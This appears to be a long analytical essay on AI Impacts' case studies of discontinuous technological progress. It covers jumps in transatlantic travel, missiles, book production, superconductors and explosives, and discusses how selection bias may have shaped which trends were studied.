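Aeroplane speeds rose fairly steadily after 1903, so the jump in ocean-crossing speed didn't come from aeroplanes suddenly becoming four times as fast. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records, by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have kept that up across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a jump. But it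 could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles.

The record for crossing the ocean therefore includes only vehicles with enough range. Gains in aeroplane speed did not affect the record until 1919, when all the gains made up to then counted towards it on a single day.

A simplified example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose liners travelled at 26 knots in 1903 and gained 0.22 knots a year, about the rate implied by the published size of the 1919 jump. Suppose aeroplanes also started at 26 knots but gained 5 knots a year, reaching 106 knots in 1919. If aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic until then, the record jumps from about 29 knots to 106, which is nearly 350 years of progress at the liners' rate.

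Now suppose the aeroplanes could cross from the start. In the first year they beat the old record by 5 knots. At the liners' pace this would have taken about 23 years, so it is a jump of about 22 years. The next year brings another jump of the same size. AI Impacts' researchers would then usually measure progress against a new trend, and the remaining gains would count as normal. The aeroplanes improve in the same way in both versions, but the range requirement turns a change in the rate of progress, with two moderate jumps at its start, into one very large jump.

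Another Atlantic crossing in 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's, fits this account. The crew flew in several legs, the longest of which covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, slower than a liner. The aircraft already flew far faster than ships, but it couldn't fly far enough for this to show up in the record.

Sempere's data on travel around the world show a jump of 11 years when aircraft entered the record in 1931, measured by travel time, or about 40 years measured by its logarithm. Pilots could land and refuel along the way, so flying far without stopping mattered less. But his methods differ from AI Impacts', so range doesn't explain the whole gap between 40 and 351 years.

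A missile's range depends directly on its speed, so the first intercontinental ballistic missile had to be fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump of around 500 years. Grace roughly calculates that the missile cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

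A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it moves much like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and launch it at the best angle of 45 degrees, then

horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 1,600 miles this gives about 6,900 knots. No slower missile can cross the Atlantic on such a path, so the first one to cross had to be enormously faster than any aeroplane of its day. To keep the jump under 100 years, the R-7 would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow lands within 300 kilometres.

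Rockets themselves seem to have improved gradually. AI Impacts found that a series of rockets between 1946 and 1957 reached increasing heights, without surprising progress over the period as a whole. Grace concludes that someone who watched rocket speeds catch up with those of aircraft could have predicted the jump. Once rockets were fast enough for an intercontinental range, the record had to jump. It might not have jumped if aeroplanes had improved as quickly as rockets, because an aeroplane might already have held a similar record.

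### Why the firing rate of guns shows no jump

The firing rate of guns is also a product feature, but AI Impacts found no jump in it. Someone had suggested breech-loading rifles as a possible jump. Soldiers load these from the rear instead of ramming powder and ball down the barrel. They are quicker to load and can be used lying down.

The best candidate was the Ferguson rifle, which British troops first used in 1777. It fired about six rounds a minute, although sources vary. The Dreyse needle gun, which the Prussian army adopted in 1841, fired at about the same rate. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) points out that well-trained British soldiers could fire about four rounds a minute with ordinary muskets by the time of the Ferguson.

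An increase from four rounds to six could still be a jump. If the firing rate had been doubling every century, a 50 per cent gain would equal about 58 years of progress. But the evidence from revolvers is more important. They developed alongside breech-loaders and seem to have fired at least as fast. Some existed well before the Ferguson, and although they were expensive and fragile, so was the Ferguson. If one of them had already matched its firing rate, the Ferguson didn't set a record.

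AI Impacts didn't have enough data on firing rates to plot a trend, and describes the data it had as consistent with continuous growth. It didn't check whether anything else made firing rates jump, and machine guns would be an obvious candidate. In the count of jumps per trend, firing rate still appears as a product feature with zero jumps, just like a trend with complete records. That zero is weak evidence that product features can progress smoothly.

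### Sorting the causes

The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun mostly reflect a sponsor's decision to build something extreme, and the Burj Khalifa and the pyramids probably do too. The technology has to exist first (the Great Eastern needed an iron hull), but the decision may come later. If few others want the same thing, the record can stand for a long time. No projectile went higher than the Paris Gun's shells until 1942, when the V-2 rocket did. The German army developed the V-2 after the Treaty of Versailles had banned the gun.

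The first telegraph cable, the 1919 flight and the R-7 each marked the point at which a faster technology became good enough for a particular task. The size of such a jump depends on how much faster the new technology is than the old one by then, and doesn't require anyone to choose an extreme design. Sponsors can still affect when the jump happens. Cyrus West Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable, raised the money again after each failure, and may have brought fast communication forward by years. But Grace doubts that he changed the size of the jumps much.

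New design principles best explain the jumps made by the Warrior and the George Washington Bridge, and explain part of the Eiffel Tower's. Other engineers can copy a principle, so further records should follow quickly. The Golden Gate Bridge reached 4,200 feet only six years after the George Washington Bridge, but the Eiffel Tower remained the tallest structure until 1930. The iron lattice made 300 metres possible, but for the next four decades hardly anyone had a reason to go higher.

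## What happened in trends that were not product features?

The 22 trends that were not product features had 15 jumps in total, all in seven of the trends. The figure of seven comes from matching the case studies to AI Impacts' category totals.

| Trend | Category | Jumps | Size in years of progress | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Industry | 5 | 161, 134, 23, 180, 138 | 0 |
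| Warmest superconductor | Technical feature | 4 | 14, 26, 140, 10 | 1 |
| Slowest light | Technical feature | 2 | 22, 37 | 0 |
| Brightest artificial light | Technical feature | 1 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Energy per weight of explosive | Technical feature | 1 | about 7,000 | 1 |
| Airspeed | Product performance proxy | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Cotton ginned per person per day | Product performance proxy | 1 | 10 to 25 | 0 |

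Book production accounts for a third of these jumps. AI Impacts reports five jumps, four of them large, for the eight trends in its smaller categories, all in one trend. Those counts match book production's, so the other seven trends had none. Without book production, the average outside product features would fall from 0.7 jumps per trend to about 0.5. Fifteen of the 22 trends, including chess programs and image recognition, had no jumps.

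### Five jumps in book production

Although book production is a total for most of a continent, it has more jumps than the average product feature.

Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced in each century from the sixth to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, they corrected a sample of surviving copies for the regions and periods it under-represents. Buringh's book *Medieval Manuscript Production in the Latin West* uses the number of surviving manuscripts and estimated loss rates to calculate how many scribes produced. For printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted new titles in library catalogues and multiplied them by an estimated average print run, which they assumed grew from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800.

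The estimated totals below come from the data behind Vikidia's chart *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*. The last column gives AI Impacts' figures for the jumps.

| Century | Books produced | Multiple of previous century | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | | |
| 7th | 11,000 | 0.8 | |
| 8th | 44,000 | 4.1 | |
| 9th | 202,000 | 4.6 | 161 |
| 10th | 136,000 | 0.7 | |
| 11th | 212,000 | 1.6 | |
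| 12th | 769,000 | 3.6 | 134 |
| 13th | 1.8 million | 2.3 | 23 |
| 14th | 2.7 million | 1.6 | |
| 15th | 17.6 million | 6.4 | 180 |
| 16th | 217 million | 12.4 | 138 (in 1550) |
| 17th | 532 million | 2.4 | |
| 18th | 984 million | 1.8 | |

Up to 1400, output grew by an average of 0.66 per cent a year, doubling every 104 years. Total output in the fifteenth century was 6.4 times that of the fourteenth. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 280 years instead of 100, so the jump is 180 years. The 138-year jump in 1550 can't be calculated from the century totals, because after 1500 AI Impacts switched to a data point every fifty years, each covering the previous hundred years.

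Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press around 1440, and printed books account for all of the fifteenth-century jump. Scribes produced 1.8 times as many manuscripts in that century as in the one before, slightly fewer than the old trend predicted. Printers added 12.6 million books to the scribes' 5 million.

The size of the jump depends on the assumed print runs, for which there is little evidence. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* describes how Frederick Goff took a religious text with more than 100 editions, assumed an average of 400 copies each, and concluded that more than 40,000 copies had gone into circulation. The jump is 180 years using Buringh and Van Zanden's assumed print runs, but about 113 years if fifteenth-century runs were half as large and about 261 if they were twice as large.

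The jump in book production that came with the printing press barely stands out from earlier ones. Production in the ninth century was 161 years ahead of its trend without any comparable invention. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval book output per person. Monasteries seem to have mattered most early on, and universities and lay readers later. The medieval jumps therefore probably reflect changes in who wanted books, and errors in the estimates, more than better ways of copying books.

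Grace judged none of the five jumps robust. If a trend is somewhat noisy and has only one data point per century, a point will sometimes land a century ahead of the curve. People at the time might also not have noticed such a jump, since output that rises 6.4-fold at a steady pace over a hundred years grows by less than 2 per cent a year.

Grace thinks the clearer effect of printing was a change in the growth rate. AI Impacts puts the doubling time at 104 years before the press and 43 years afterwards. The century totals imply slightly slower growth after 1500, with a doubling about every 52 years.

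This faster growth didn't last. Output rose twelvefold from the fifteenth century to the sixteenth, but only about 4.5-fold over the following two centuries, doubling about every 92 years. This was not much faster than in the Middle Ages. So the press may have caused one step spread over a century or two, rather than a permanently faster trend. Buringh and Van Zanden regard their figures as low estimates, and if they underestimated later print runs more than earlier ones, the slowdown was milder than it looks.

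### An unclear record of book prices

Printing may have caused an abrupt fall in the price of books even though the number of books did not jump. AI Impacts used the economic historian Gregory Clark's series of book prices in England, divided by the cost of living to remove inflation. The series has two large drops, one around 1350 and one after the arrival of printing. The economist Timothy Irwin attributes the first to paper replacing parchment.

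Whether the second drop, which came with printing, is a jump depends on where the trend starts. If the trend includes only the prices between the two drops, the second drop would be a jump under a wide range of plausible trends. If it also includes the first drop, printed books could be the next step in a decline that began with paper. Clark found only 32 price quotes from before 1450, and the prices vary with the size and quality of the manuscript. AI Impacts therefore drew no firm conclusion, and the trend counts as having no jumps.

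Other measures of cost changed by very different amounts. Our World in Data cites the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's comparison of a printer and a scribe. In Florence in 1483, the Ripoli Press produced 1,025 copies of a work for three florins, while a scribe would have produced one copy for one florin. The cost per copy fell by a factor of about 341.

Clark's measure of productivity, which compares a craftsman's wage with the price of a standard book, rose only 20-fold over two centuries. In the Netherlands, the real price of books fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. AI Impacts calls the Dutch fall relatively abrupt, but has no earlier Dutch prices to compare it with.

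These figures come from different places and periods, so they aren't a clean test. Still, the measure most directly tied to the press changed the most. Buyers also paid for paper, binding and transport, and printing did much less to reduce those costs.

### Syphilis before and after penicillin

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, listed several ways penicillin could have been a jump. It might have cured far more patients than earlier drugs, cost far less than expected, or suddenly changed life expectancy or how common a disease was. AI Impacts chose syphilis as the test because treating it was one of the drug's main early uses.

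The Cleveland Clinic estimates that about one American in ten had the disease in the 1930s, before penicillin, with almost half a million new infections a year. Deaths fell rapidly during the 1940s, which many doctors credit to penicillin.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from the trend was a drop around 1940, equal to five years of progress. Penicillin came too late to have caused it. By June 1942, American manufacturers had made only enough of the drug to treat ten patients, and doctors first used it against syphilis in 1943, on four people.

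The only other cause AI Impacts could identify was a national campaign of public education, blood tests and a network of clinics, which Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

Reported cases fell by around 80 per cent over fifteen years. The largest single-year change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress. But the data begin in 1941, so they show only three years of trend before mass production of penicillin. Cases also rose in 1943 by at least as much as they fell in any later year. The lack of a jump in cases is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of one in deaths.

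Case numbers also depend on much more than the quality of treatment. In a 2026 analysis reported by epocrates, a medical reference service, Beheshti and colleagues estimate that the United States would have had 81 per cent fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008 without HIV drugs. People with HIV lived longer, and others changed their sexual behaviour because the risk seemed lower. So a medical advance can increase cases of another disease even if it clearly helps the patients who receive it.

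AI Impacts also asked whether penicillin was much better in practice than the earlier treatment, which combined arsenic compounds with bismuth, a metal, and took about a year. Reported cure rates for the earlier treatment were above 90 per cent among patients who completed it. A 1962 review by the physician R. R. Willcox gives penicillin's success rate in the United States as 85 per cent before May 1944 and 60 per cent after that, so penicillin was no improvement by this measure.

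Penicillin cured more patients because more of them could tolerate the full course. Perhaps only a quarter of patients on the older treatment received enough arsenic and bismuth to cure them, because the course was long and the drugs were toxic. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. So of every hundred patients who started the older treatment, about 23 would have completed it and recovered, compared with perhaps 60 to 85 for penicillin. This calculation is rough, since the sources may define success differently and some patients who stopped early may have recovered.

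Even a threefold or fourfold improvement isn't necessarily a jump if the previous improvement was just as large. Until 1910, the usual treatment for syphilis was mercury. Attendants rubbed it into the patient's skin several times a day in a hot room, sometimes for over a month at a time, and treatment could go on for years. Many patients died of mercury poisoning, and physicians doubted that the treatment worked. Salvarsan, the arsenic drug that replaced mercury, was so much better that people called it the "magic bullet".

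Penicillin was the second enormous improvement in about 35 years. AI Impacts tentatively guesses that it was not a large jump in the overall burden of treatment, including side effects. It had no numbers for that burden, so the guess is based on a qualitative account.

### Superconductors, accelerators and cables

The clearest jump outside product features is in the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. Each superconductor works only below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first known superconductor, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. Physicists discovered mercury's superconductivity in 1911 and slowly raised the record over the following decades. In 1957 they developed a theory of superconductivity that seemed to rule out superconductors that work above about 30 K.

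While most researchers looked for better alloys, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller concentrated on oxides from 1983, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 K. The discovery shocked theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, and Grace doesn't consider the jump robust. The robust jump came in 1987 with a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, which still superconducted above 90 K.

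The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year. At that rate, a gain of roughly 60 K would take almost 150 years, which fits AI Impacts' figure of 140 years for the jump. By 1988, the record was around 125 K.

Each material has its own threshold, so the record mostly moves when someone finds a better material, and the size of the move depends on how much better that material is. The discovery of one surprising ceramic also gave researchers a family of similar ones to try. Grace wonders why the least impressive member of the family came first. She suspects that many members were unimpressive, and that a material becomes famous only if someone finds it before the better ones.

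Particle accelerators, which speed up subatomic particles, show that trends in basic physics can also be smooth. AI Impacts examined the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle gets closer to the speed of light. None of the three had a jump of ten years or more. One possible reason is that engineers can raise the energy gradually by building a longer or stronger machine, whereas they can't obtain a material with whatever threshold they choose. But shipbuilders could also lengthen ships gradually, and ship sizes still jumped, so this can't be the whole explanation.

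Telecommunications also progressed smoothly, although AI Impacts seems to have counted some of its trends as product features. It examined the amount of information multiplied by distance for all technologies, the same quantity for optical fibres alone from 1975 to 2000, and the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. These cables were copper before 1980 and glass fibre afterwards, so replacing one material with a very different one doesn't always cause a jump, at least in total capacity.

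The other technical trends with jumps were less clear. Argon flashes in 1943 put the brightest artificial light about 1,000 years ahead of its trend, but Grace does not consider this robust. Slow light jumped twice in group index, a measure of how much a material slows a pulse of light, but the trend before those jumps was also unclear.

The two large robust jumps among the technical features, in high-temperature superconductors and nuclear weapons, both came soon after a major change in basic physics. Grace is unsure whether such discoveries are especially likely to produce jumps. She counts about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, so a few might turn up on any list. Many of them, such as a better understanding of pulsars, did not immediately let anyone do something new. AI Impacts found no jumps from penicillin, which is also among the 70.

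### Nuclear weapons and the cotton gin on two measures

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case of an invention that caused a jump on one measure and was hardly noticeable on another. The power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945.

AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years, treating the earlier growth as exponential. The rounded figures above give about 5,600 years. The same figures would put the bomb about three million years early if the earlier growth were treated as linear. The jump is very large by any of these estimates, but the number of years means little beyond that.

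Grace lists several possible reasons for it:

- The energy came from a new source. Earlier explosives release chemical energy, while nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus, which holds far more for the same weight.
- A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so there is a threshold to cross.
- Physicists seem to have understood that such a weapon was possible only after it was already worth a huge effort to develop one.
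- The American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

The last of these also helps explain why cost-effectiveness looks so different. If a bomb releases 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT but also costs 4,500 times as much, a dollar buys the same amount of explosive energy as before. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, let alone abruptly cheaper. The evidence for this is weak, and costs are harder to establish than energy. But the cost estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to hide a jump as large as the one in energy.

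Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a more modest example. AI Impacts estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, although the data are noisy and unreliable. The gin may also have caused a moderate sudden drop in the cost of ginning a given value of cotton, but AI Impacts tentatively doubts that the drop was large.

American cotton production, by contrast, seems to have followed the same very fast growth trend before and after the gin. People also kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years. Production depended too on land, demand from textile mills, and the labour of the enslaved people who grew and picked much of the crop. The steady trend doesn't show that the gin was unimportant, because growth that fast might have slowed without better gins.

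### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

Some trends did more than jump and then continue as before. Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends that had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She made the count at a glance and warns that it needs checking. AI Impacts' case studies describe five changes of this kind outside product features:

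| Trend | Earlier growth | Later growth | Associated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book production | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | Printing press |
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 |
| Brightest artificial light | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year | Argon flashes, 1943, followed by lasers |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 |
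| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | Shortly after the first jet-propelled car |

AI Impacts counted no jumps in land speed, so land speed is probably the one trend of the 15 whose change didn't coincide with a jump.

If Grace's count is right, at least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump also had a sharp change in growth, compared with at most one of the 18 without. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump.

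Part of this association comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a trend gains 1 unit a year and then switches to 10. With yearly data, the first point after the switch shows 10 years of progress at the old rate, so it is nine years early, just too little to count as a jump. With a point every five years, the first one shows 50 years of progress at the old rate, so it is 45 years early. The same change in growth counts as a jump only in the second series, although the only sudden change in either was the growth rate.

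Comparing the size of a jump with the growth rate that followed helps to separate a real leap from the start of faster growth. The Fairey Delta 2 was about 300 miles an hour ahead of the trend, which was 19 years of progress at the old rate of 16 miles an hour a year. At the new rate of 129 miles an hour a year, this is less than two and a half years of progress, so the jump was mostly the start of a faster period. YBa2Cu3O7 raised the superconductor temperature record by about 60 K, which is more than ten years of progress even at the new rate of 5.7 K a year, so it was a real leap as well as the start of faster growth.

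### Do broad trends bend where narrow ones leap?

These cases suggest that inventions may cause leaps in narrow features of a product, but change the growth rate of the total for the whole industry or society. Printing fits this pattern best. The cost of duplicating a book seems to have dropped by a factor of hundreds, while the number of books grew faster for a century or more.

Grace points out that a trend can bend without any leap. A new technology may start well below the existing one but grow faster, until it overtakes it and determines how fast the whole trend grows. Printed books could have done this gradually. By the end of the fifteenth century they outnumbered that century's manuscripts, and in 1550 alone printers produced about 3 million books, more than scribes produced in the entire fourteenth century. The trend in total book production would bend when printing became a large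 part of it, even if printing itself had grown smoothly.

The other inventions fit less well. The trend in US cotton production didn't visibly change when Whitney's gin arrived. The first Atlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message two thousand years ahead of its earlier trend, but the broader measure of information multiplied by distance neither jumped nor sharply changed its rate of growth. Syphilis deaths started to fall faster about two years before there was enough penicillin to make a difference.

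Only one of the four inventions therefore clearly supports the generalisation, and even there the evidence for the narrow side of the comparison is weak. AI Impacts wanted to know how many pages a worker could produce in an hour before and after the press, but found no data. The estimate of a 341-fold drop in cost is based on one printer, one scribe's fee and one book.

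## Did the researchers look where jumps were already suspected?

The gap between product features and other trends may come partly from how AI Impacts chose what to study. Grace notes in a footnote that product features jump more often and also make up a large part of the sample. She takes this as "some evidence that we successfully directed our attention toward more discontinuous things". She suggests, as an alternative, that jumps in product features are easier to measure.

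Looking mostly at a jumpy class of trends wouldn't by itself create a false gap. Suppose product features really jump more, and the researchers guessed this and studied sixteen of them instead of five. The average across all trends would rise, but the average per product feature would stay about the same. A false gap would appear only if the researchers were better at picking out the jumpy trends among product features than among the rest. Grace raises this possibility in another footnote, where she imagines that two types of trend jump equally often but outsiders are better at recognising the jumps in one.

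### How AI Impacts chose its trends

The project started from about ninety suggested technologies or trends that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts, the suggestions came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, personal communications, and Google image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers came across more candidates while working on others.

One invention can affect many measures, so even with a suggested subject, the researchers had to choose which trend to study. They chose measures partly by how likely a jump seemed and partly by how easily they could get clear data. They could therefore have favoured jumps both when choosing the subject and when choosing the measure.

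The researchers avoided measures that seemed bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They also wanted to avoid measures very close to ones they already knew had jumped, but they can't have applied this rule strictly, because the sample includes four overlapping trends in structure height.

AI Impacts says its sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It wanted to learn how easy such jumps are to find and when they tend to arise. Estimating how common they are in some well-defined class of trends would have been much harder, partly because good data are rare.

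About fifty suggestions remained unfinished or untouched. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) describes 21 different ones, and few of them look like product features. How long a submarine can stay under water is probably a product feature, but most of the 21 are about cost, efficiency or how well something does its job, such as the time needed to sew a shirt or the number of aircraft shot down per shell fired.

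Some of these may well be jumps. According to the US Geological Survey, the price of aluminium fell from $8 a pound in 1887 to $0.58 by 1895, after falling only $1 in the previous fifteen years. This is a jump of about 103 years if the earlier prices are extrapolated with a straight line, or about 326 years with an exponential. If the figures are right, this is a large jump outside product features, but other sources conflict with them, and some may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

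Other suggested jumps looked less impressive on closer inspection. An infrared detector cooled with liquid helium was about 10,000 times as sensitive as uncooled ones, but at least four other detectors had sensitivities in between. The Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser, used about 60 per cent less energy than a method from eight years earlier. That method had been at least a 50 per cent improvement on one from two years before. The Haber process seems to have been the ordinary improvement that happened to make ammonia affordable, although AI Impacts later withdrew its verdict because of a complication in the data.

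### How selection can create a gap

Suppose two classes each contain 100 trends, 10 of which have jumps. Outsiders suggest 80 per cent of the trends with jumps in class A but 20 per cent of those in class B. They also wrongly suggest 10 per cent of the smooth trends in each class.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with jumps | 10 | 10 |
| Jumping trends suggested | 8 | 2 |
| Smooth trends suggested | 9 | 9 |
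| Share of suggested trends with jumps | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

Someone who studied only the suggested trends would conclude that class A jumps about 2.6 times as often as class B, although the two are identical. The real ratio is similar, with at least one jump in 81 per cent of product features and 32 per cent of other trends, so selection might appear to explain the whole difference.

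The ratio is a poor guide, however, because both percentages are much higher in the real sample. Odds make the comparison easier:

odds of a jump in the sample = odds in the whole class × (share of jumping trends chosen ÷ share of smooth trends chosen)

The term in brackets measures how strongly selection favours jumps. It is 8 in class A and 2 in class B, so selection is four times as strong in class A. In the real sample, 13 product features had jumps and 3 didn't, so the odds of a jump were 4.3. Among the other trends, 7 had jumps and 15 didn't, so the odds were 0.47. If the two classes really jumped equally often, selection must have been about nine times as strong among product features.

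People often suggested a technology or an event rather than a particular measure, so counting subjects may be fairer. Seven of the nine product-feature subjects had some jump, as did seven of the other twelve. That difference was weak evidence anyway, and selection would need to be only 2.5 times as strong among product features to explain it. Large robust jumps appeared in seven of the nine product-feature subjects and two of the other twelve, and selection would need to be 17.5 times as strong to explain that difference. These counts are small, and if one more of the other twelve subjects had a large robust jump, the 17.5 would fall to 10.5.

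Outsiders plausibly notice jumps in product features more easily than jumps in other trends. A ship five times as heavy as any earlier ship is hard to miss, and anyone can look up a list of the tallest buildings. Noticing a jump in the number of books produced per century requires estimates that few people have seen.

People may also have suggested poor candidates in the other categories because those candidates were famous. Penicillin and the printing press are obvious suggestions because they mattered so much, but Grace's impression is that importance and jumps are only loosely connected. Neither invention caused a robust jump in the trends AI Impacts examined. We would expect this if outsiders are bad at spotting jumps in such trends, but also if such trends have few jumps.

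### Can selection explain many jumps per trend?

Selection less easily explains why product features jump so many times. People usually suggest a single event, such as the Great Eastern, and the trend that the researchers then study may contain other jumps that nobody suggested. The naval records used for comparison with the Great Eastern contain eleven jumps in tonnage, and probably nobody suggested all of them.

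As a rough correction, we can remove one jump from every trend that has any, assuming someone suggested each of those trends because of a single jump. Product features then have 60 jumps in 16 trends, or 3.8 per trend, while the other trends have 8 in 22, or 0.4 per trend. The difference between the two rates shrinks slightly, but their ratio rises from almost 7 to about 10.

One jump isn't always enough to remove. Suppose each jump has the same small chance of catching someone's eye, so that a trend with five jumps is five times as likely to end up in the sample as a trend with one. Then

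average jumps in chosen trends = true average + variance ÷ true average

where the variance measures how much the number of jumps differs between trends. If jumps arrive at random and at the same rate in every trend, the variance equals the average and selection adds exactly one jump. But if half the trends have five jumps and half have none, the true average is 2.5 and the chosen trends average 5.

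So selection could have inflated the average for product features considerably, but only by favouring trends that really did have many jumps. If product features were no jumpier than the rest, there would have to be many costs, totals and physical quantities with four or five jumps each that nobody brought to AI Impacts' attention. Book production and superconductors show that trends outside product features can have that many jumps, but none of the other 20 had more than two.

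Adding the unfinished suggestions would make little difference to the average number of jumps per trend outside product features. If all 21 on the list belonged there and each had exactly one jump, the average would rise only from 0.7 to 0.8. The share of these trends with a jump would rise more, from 32 to 65 per cent, much closer to the 81 per cent for product features.

Many early suggestions turned out to be smooth, which Grace took as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the team received better suggestions and found many jumps where it wasn't specifically looking for them. She now thinks that there are "a few around" and that the deliberate search was ineffective. If she is right, the researchers' attention is less likely to explain most of the gap.

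### How common are jumps overall?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. Grace also gives the following rates for such jumps:

| Large robust jumps | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Number per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

A rate of 0.001 a year means roughly a one in ten chance per century, if the rate stays constant. Jumps account for a much larger share of progress than of data points because a single jump can add more progress than decades of ordinary improvement.

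The overall figure of 32 per cent is a poor starting estimate for either kind of trend, because the two kinds differ greatly. Grace's ten events match ten of the 16 product features (63 per cent) and two of the 22 other trends (9 per cent).

Because the researchers chose trends that they thought might jump, AI Impacts (2015) says that the results are only a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. For example, if the researchers were five times as likely to choose a trend with a large robust jump as one without, the formula for odds gives a true share of about 8 per cent instead of 32.

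The figure isn't a strict upper bound, because missing data can hide jumps. For seven trends, the researchers mostly just checked whether a single development could have been a jump, usually because data were scarce. None of the seven counts as having one. Requiring jumps to be robust also excludes real jumps whose earlier history is too poorly recorded.

### A survey of fifty technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He judged whether progress in each technology had ever jumped, mostly by reading its Wikipedia entry, and didn't require numerical data.

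He concluded that 19 technologies had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the fifty technologies. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust jump, or about 8 per cent of the fifty, the same as in the example above.

He estimated the yearly rate of big jumps in two ways. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, a big jump took 1,055 years on average, or about 0.1 per cent a year. That count includes the long early histories of printing and aluminium. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year. That rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point.

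A researcher from AI Impacts replied that Sempere's survey and the project's 32 per cent measure different things. The survey gives roughly the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates for a jump, while the 32 per cent is the share of strong candidates that turn out to have a large robust jump. Multiplying the two gives about 8 per cent, in line with Sempere's guess.

Eight technologies were in both studies. Sempere had judged a big jump plausible in seven of them, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. AI Impacts may have measured the wrong thing in some of the other five, but the comparison suggests that reading a technology's history is an unreliable way to find jumps. Sempere warned that eight cases are too few to conclude much from.

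The researcher also objected that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are so broad that at least one of the many technologies within them is likely to jump. To check this, Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps were equally common in both (24 per cent), but medium jumps were more common in the broad categories (29 per cent against 10 per cent).

Sempere gave one verdict for each technology, whether it might have jumped in price, speed, accuracy or anything else, and didn't compare product features with totals. His reasons suggest that several of the big jumps are at least partly about price or output. He mentions the cheapness of aluminium, the speed of Ford's car production, the price of transistor radios, and the growth of the petroleum industry after about 1850. None of the twelve big jumps is about the record size of an object.

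Glass shows why such cases are interesting but hard to use. Sempere rates its jump as medium and records that a bottle-blowing machine of 1905 reduced the cost of a gross (144 bottles) from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. Even if the cost had been halving every decade, a fifteenfold drop would equal about 39 years of progress. But Sempere compares the machine with hand-blowing and gives no earlier prices. If intermediate machines came first, the jump could turn out to be several smaller steps, as it did for infrared detectors.

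His survey therefore makes it less likely that jumps in price and output are rare, but it doesn't show how they compare with jumps in product features. It also relies on his judgement alone, and he says his interest in jumps could have led him to see too many.

### Costs that fall steadily

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data that they hadn't chosen for jumps. They collected 66 series of unit costs or prices, mainly because the data were available, and kept 53 in which the cost had clearly fallen. The series cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances, food and DNA sequencing.

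They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

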